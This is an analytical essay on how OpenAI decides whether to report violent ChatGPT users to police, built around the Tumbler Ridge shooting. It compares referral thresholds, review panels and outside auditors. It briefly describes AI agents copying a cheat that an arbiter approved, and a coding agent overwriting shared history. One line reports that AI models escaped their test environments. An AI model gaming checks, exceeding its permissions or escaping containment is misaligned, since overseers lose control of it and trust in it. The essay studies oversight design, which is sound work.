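OpenAI has a threshold for reporting ChatGPT users to the police, and it applies to every account that its systems flag for violence. If OpenAI decides not to report someone, no further layer reviews the decision.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and people reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The user then opened a second account, which the company's system for detecting repeat violators missed.

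On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It contacted the police after the attack and said it had considered alerting them the year before, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

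The Wall Street Journal first reported a disagreement inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some urged senior management to contact the police, but management decided against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also summarised the Journal's reporting in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, but wrote that the group of employees itself decided not to contact the police.

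*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the allegations in 37 lawsuits filed by people affected by the shooting. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The newer complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified the decision. It makes the claim about who decided "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim direct knowledge.

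British Columbia has also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. But Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its claim doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said they report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any role. The statement NPR quoted doesn't identify who made the decision. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. In September, OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the families' lawsuits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to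 dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

### What went wrong at the top

The lower layers flagged the first account about eight months before the attack, so *f* and *r* in the earlier formula were both 1. The path failed at *u*, the arbiter's ruling. That ruling could have been wrong because the threshold was wrong or because the arbiter misapplied it, but in either case nobody had the power to correct the ruling.

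The strongest evidence is against the threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. This explanation is plausible, although a company under this much pressure has reason to offer it. The attack was still about eight months away, so a rule that required imminent danger could have excluded the case even if everyone applied it correctly.

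The date of the change matters too. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". OpenAI did not answer repeated questions from Global News about when the changes took effect. If the looser criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and it might have found this one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the AI minister asked in March for a review of that kind, covering every message flagged in the past year.

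The case against the arbiter is weaker, because it depends mostly on claims OpenAI disputes. Some employees read the chats and wanted to call the police, so the decision wasn't obvious. But we know about this account because of what its user later did. There may have been many similar accounts whose users never hurt anyone, and the people deciding in June 2025 couldn't tell whether this user would.

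The lack of another route probably made the wrong threshold harder to correct. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a user can appeal a ban, but it describes no equivalent for a reviewer who thinks OpenAI should have told the police. The future victims can't appeal either, because they don't know about the decision, so there may be no one to contest a wrongful decision to stay silent. In this case the disagreement became public only after the shooting.

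Even a referral might not have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to act, but they might have known more than OpenAI did. The Decoder notes that the user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on Roblox, a gaming platform. Each company could see only what the user did on its own platform.

### The cost of telling the police more often

People discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are writing fiction, following the news, angry, or afraid. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, describes the outrage when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may report users to the police. If people think a chatbot may report them, some with violent thoughts may hide those thoughts or use a service that doesn't scan conversations.

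Suppose that OpenAI's systems flag 10,000 accounts a year and that five of the flagged users will attack someone. With a strict threshold, OpenAI refers 200 accounts to the police, including two of the five. With a looser one, it refers 2,000, including four of the five. The looser threshold warns the police about two more attackers, but it also refers 1,798 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 900 for each additional attacker.

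Whether a referral to the police is worthwhile depends heavily on what they do. A phone call or a visit from a social worker is a small imposition for a chance to stop a shooting, but weeks in jail are not. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child or put an innocent man in jail.

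OpenAI could reduce the second risk by sending the police enough context to judge the messages, but that would reveal more of the user's private conversation.

### What 200 referrals can't show

OpenAI's process now has more steps. According to its April 2026 account, trained staff assess flagged activity, and the most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada that it would give Canadian police a direct contact, better detect people who return after a ban, and periodically check the thresholds that its automated systems use.

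In October OpenAI announced measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). These measures are much less serious for a harmless user than a police referral. But a user can switch to another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

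In the same post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Governments made only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that most of what the police learn from OpenAI in urgent cases depends on OpenAI's own threshold.

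The figure of 200 referrals doesn't show whether the new threshold works. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no total for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Even with these, we couldn't tell how many dangerous users OpenAI failed to refer, because 200 referrals could include nearly every dangerous user or only one in ten. To estimate how many it missed, OpenAI could have outside experts examine a random sample of flagged accounts that it did not refer. It could also ask police forces which referrals turned out to be justified.

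OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it will choose which data to include. More referrals mean more work for its reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material it receives.

### How one ruling becomes many

A final ruling can shape later cases even if nobody intended to set a rule. Suppose an arbiter wrongly decides that "clean up the PR" allows a coding agent to overwrite shared history, and the team adds the ruling to its written policy as an example. Every later reviewer who follows the policy will repeat the mistake. If the original ruling had a 2% chance of being wrong, there is now a 2% chance that every case decided by following it is wrong too.

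Training can also concentrate error. A developer might train the first layer on the arbiter's past rulings so that fewer cases need escalation. If the arbiter's errors are scattered, the layer may still learn the right pattern because most of the examples are correct, but it will learn any error the arbiter makes consistently.

Mistaken approvals are especially hard to correct. Once the first layer has learned to allow something, such cases stop reaching the arbiter, who then can't reconsider the ruling. Complaints can expose a mistaken block, because the person blocked has a reason to object.

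If AI agents can read each other's work and an arbiter accepts one agent's cheat, the others may treat the cheat as allowed and copy it.

One wrong approval could lead many agents to cheat. Suppose three honest agents see each cheating agent, and 40% of them copy it. Each cheating agent then leads to 1.2 more on average, so cheating spreads until few honest agents are left to copy it. If only 30% copy it, each cheating agent leads to 0.9 more and the spread dies out. This calculation is rough because real agents may share neighbours or see several agents cheat.

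Correct rulings may not stop cheating from spreading, because an agent could also pick up an idea from a cheat that the arbiter rejected. A designer may therefore need to keep rejected cheats out of the records that other agents read. But agents that share less information will also learn less from each other's good work.

### Panels and objections from staff

The simplest alternative to a single arbiter is to have several people decide. The effect depends on how many of them must agree, as in hierarchies and polyarchies. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous users and wrongly wants to refer 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

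| Who can cause a referral | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One arbiter | 30% | 1% |
| A majority of three | 22% | 0.03% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 3% |
| Any one of twelve | Almost none | 11% |
| One arbiter, or a second one if any of twelve staff object | 9% | 1.1% |

A majority vote among three arbiters mainly prevents needless referrals here. It takes three times as much work as a single arbiter and doesn't help if all three apply the same wrong threshold. The arbiters should record their votes before they discuss the case, since the minority judges in Carro and colleagues' panels tended to give in.

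Letting any of a dozen employees call the police would catch nearly every dangerous user but refer 11% of the harmless ones. The last row in the table shows a better compromise, in which an objection sends the case to a second arbiter instead of triggering a referral. The share of dangerous users missed falls from 30% to 9%, with almost no increase in needless referrals. However, the second arbiter has to review about 11% of the harmless cases, including some that staff raise only because they dislike the first ruling.

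A second arbiter would help less if it shared the first's blind spots, so it should be free to question the threshold itself. Some evidence from hospitals suggests that staff objections are worth hearing. Under Martha's Rule, 61% of calls from staff helped identify a patient who was getting worse.

It also matters who hears the objection, because the people at the top may have a deadline to meet. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees took their concerns to top executives months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives told them that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

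### Arbiters from outside the company

In Bond's report for NPR, Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, objects that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. A conflict of interest can affect a decision even if everyone involved is sincere. A company gets bad publicity if it reports innocent users, but other people suffer most of the harm if it fails to report a dangerous one.

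An independent arbiter would not have that conflict, but could have a different one. If the public blames it for every missed attack and never hears about needless referrals, its safest choice is to refer nearly everyone, so it would make sense to judge it on both kinds of error. It would also be slower, know less about the product, and be one more party reading private conversations.

Governments could instead set the threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the federal government to bring chatbots under its planned online safety law. A legal standard would stop companies from choosing the threshold that suits them, and the public could see and debate that standard. But it would concentrate error further, because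 a mistake in the standard would affect every company at once. A minimum standard would reduce that risk, since companies could still refer cases that fall below it.

### Written reasons and later review

Writing down reasons takes less work than adding another arbiter. For each decision not to refer, the arbiter could record which part of the threshold the case failed to meet and what new evidence would change the ruling. If OpenAI later dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent, it could find the cases it had rejected on that ground and reopen them first. At ten minutes each, writing reasons for 10,000 flagged accounts would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

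Lawyers may object to written reasons because they can become evidence in a lawsuit. Arbiters who worry about this may write reasons too vague or defensive to help a later reviewer. A model can write reasons with little effort, but its explanation may not match what led to the ruling.

Outside reviewers could check a sample of past decisions. Their review would come too late for the cases in the sample, but it could well find a rule that is wrong for a whole class of cases, because even ten cases can reveal one. The reviewers would have to judge each case on its merits, since a reviewer who checks only whether staff followed the threshold would approve every ruling that correctly applied a bad one.

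Such a review depends on access to the records. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the details of the chats became public only in September 2026, through an investigation by Mother Jones. OpenAI has a duty to protect its users' privacy, but it could let a few vetted reviewers read the relevant chats under a confidentiality agreement. The remaining drawback is that another stranger would read the chats of flagged users who did nothing wrong.
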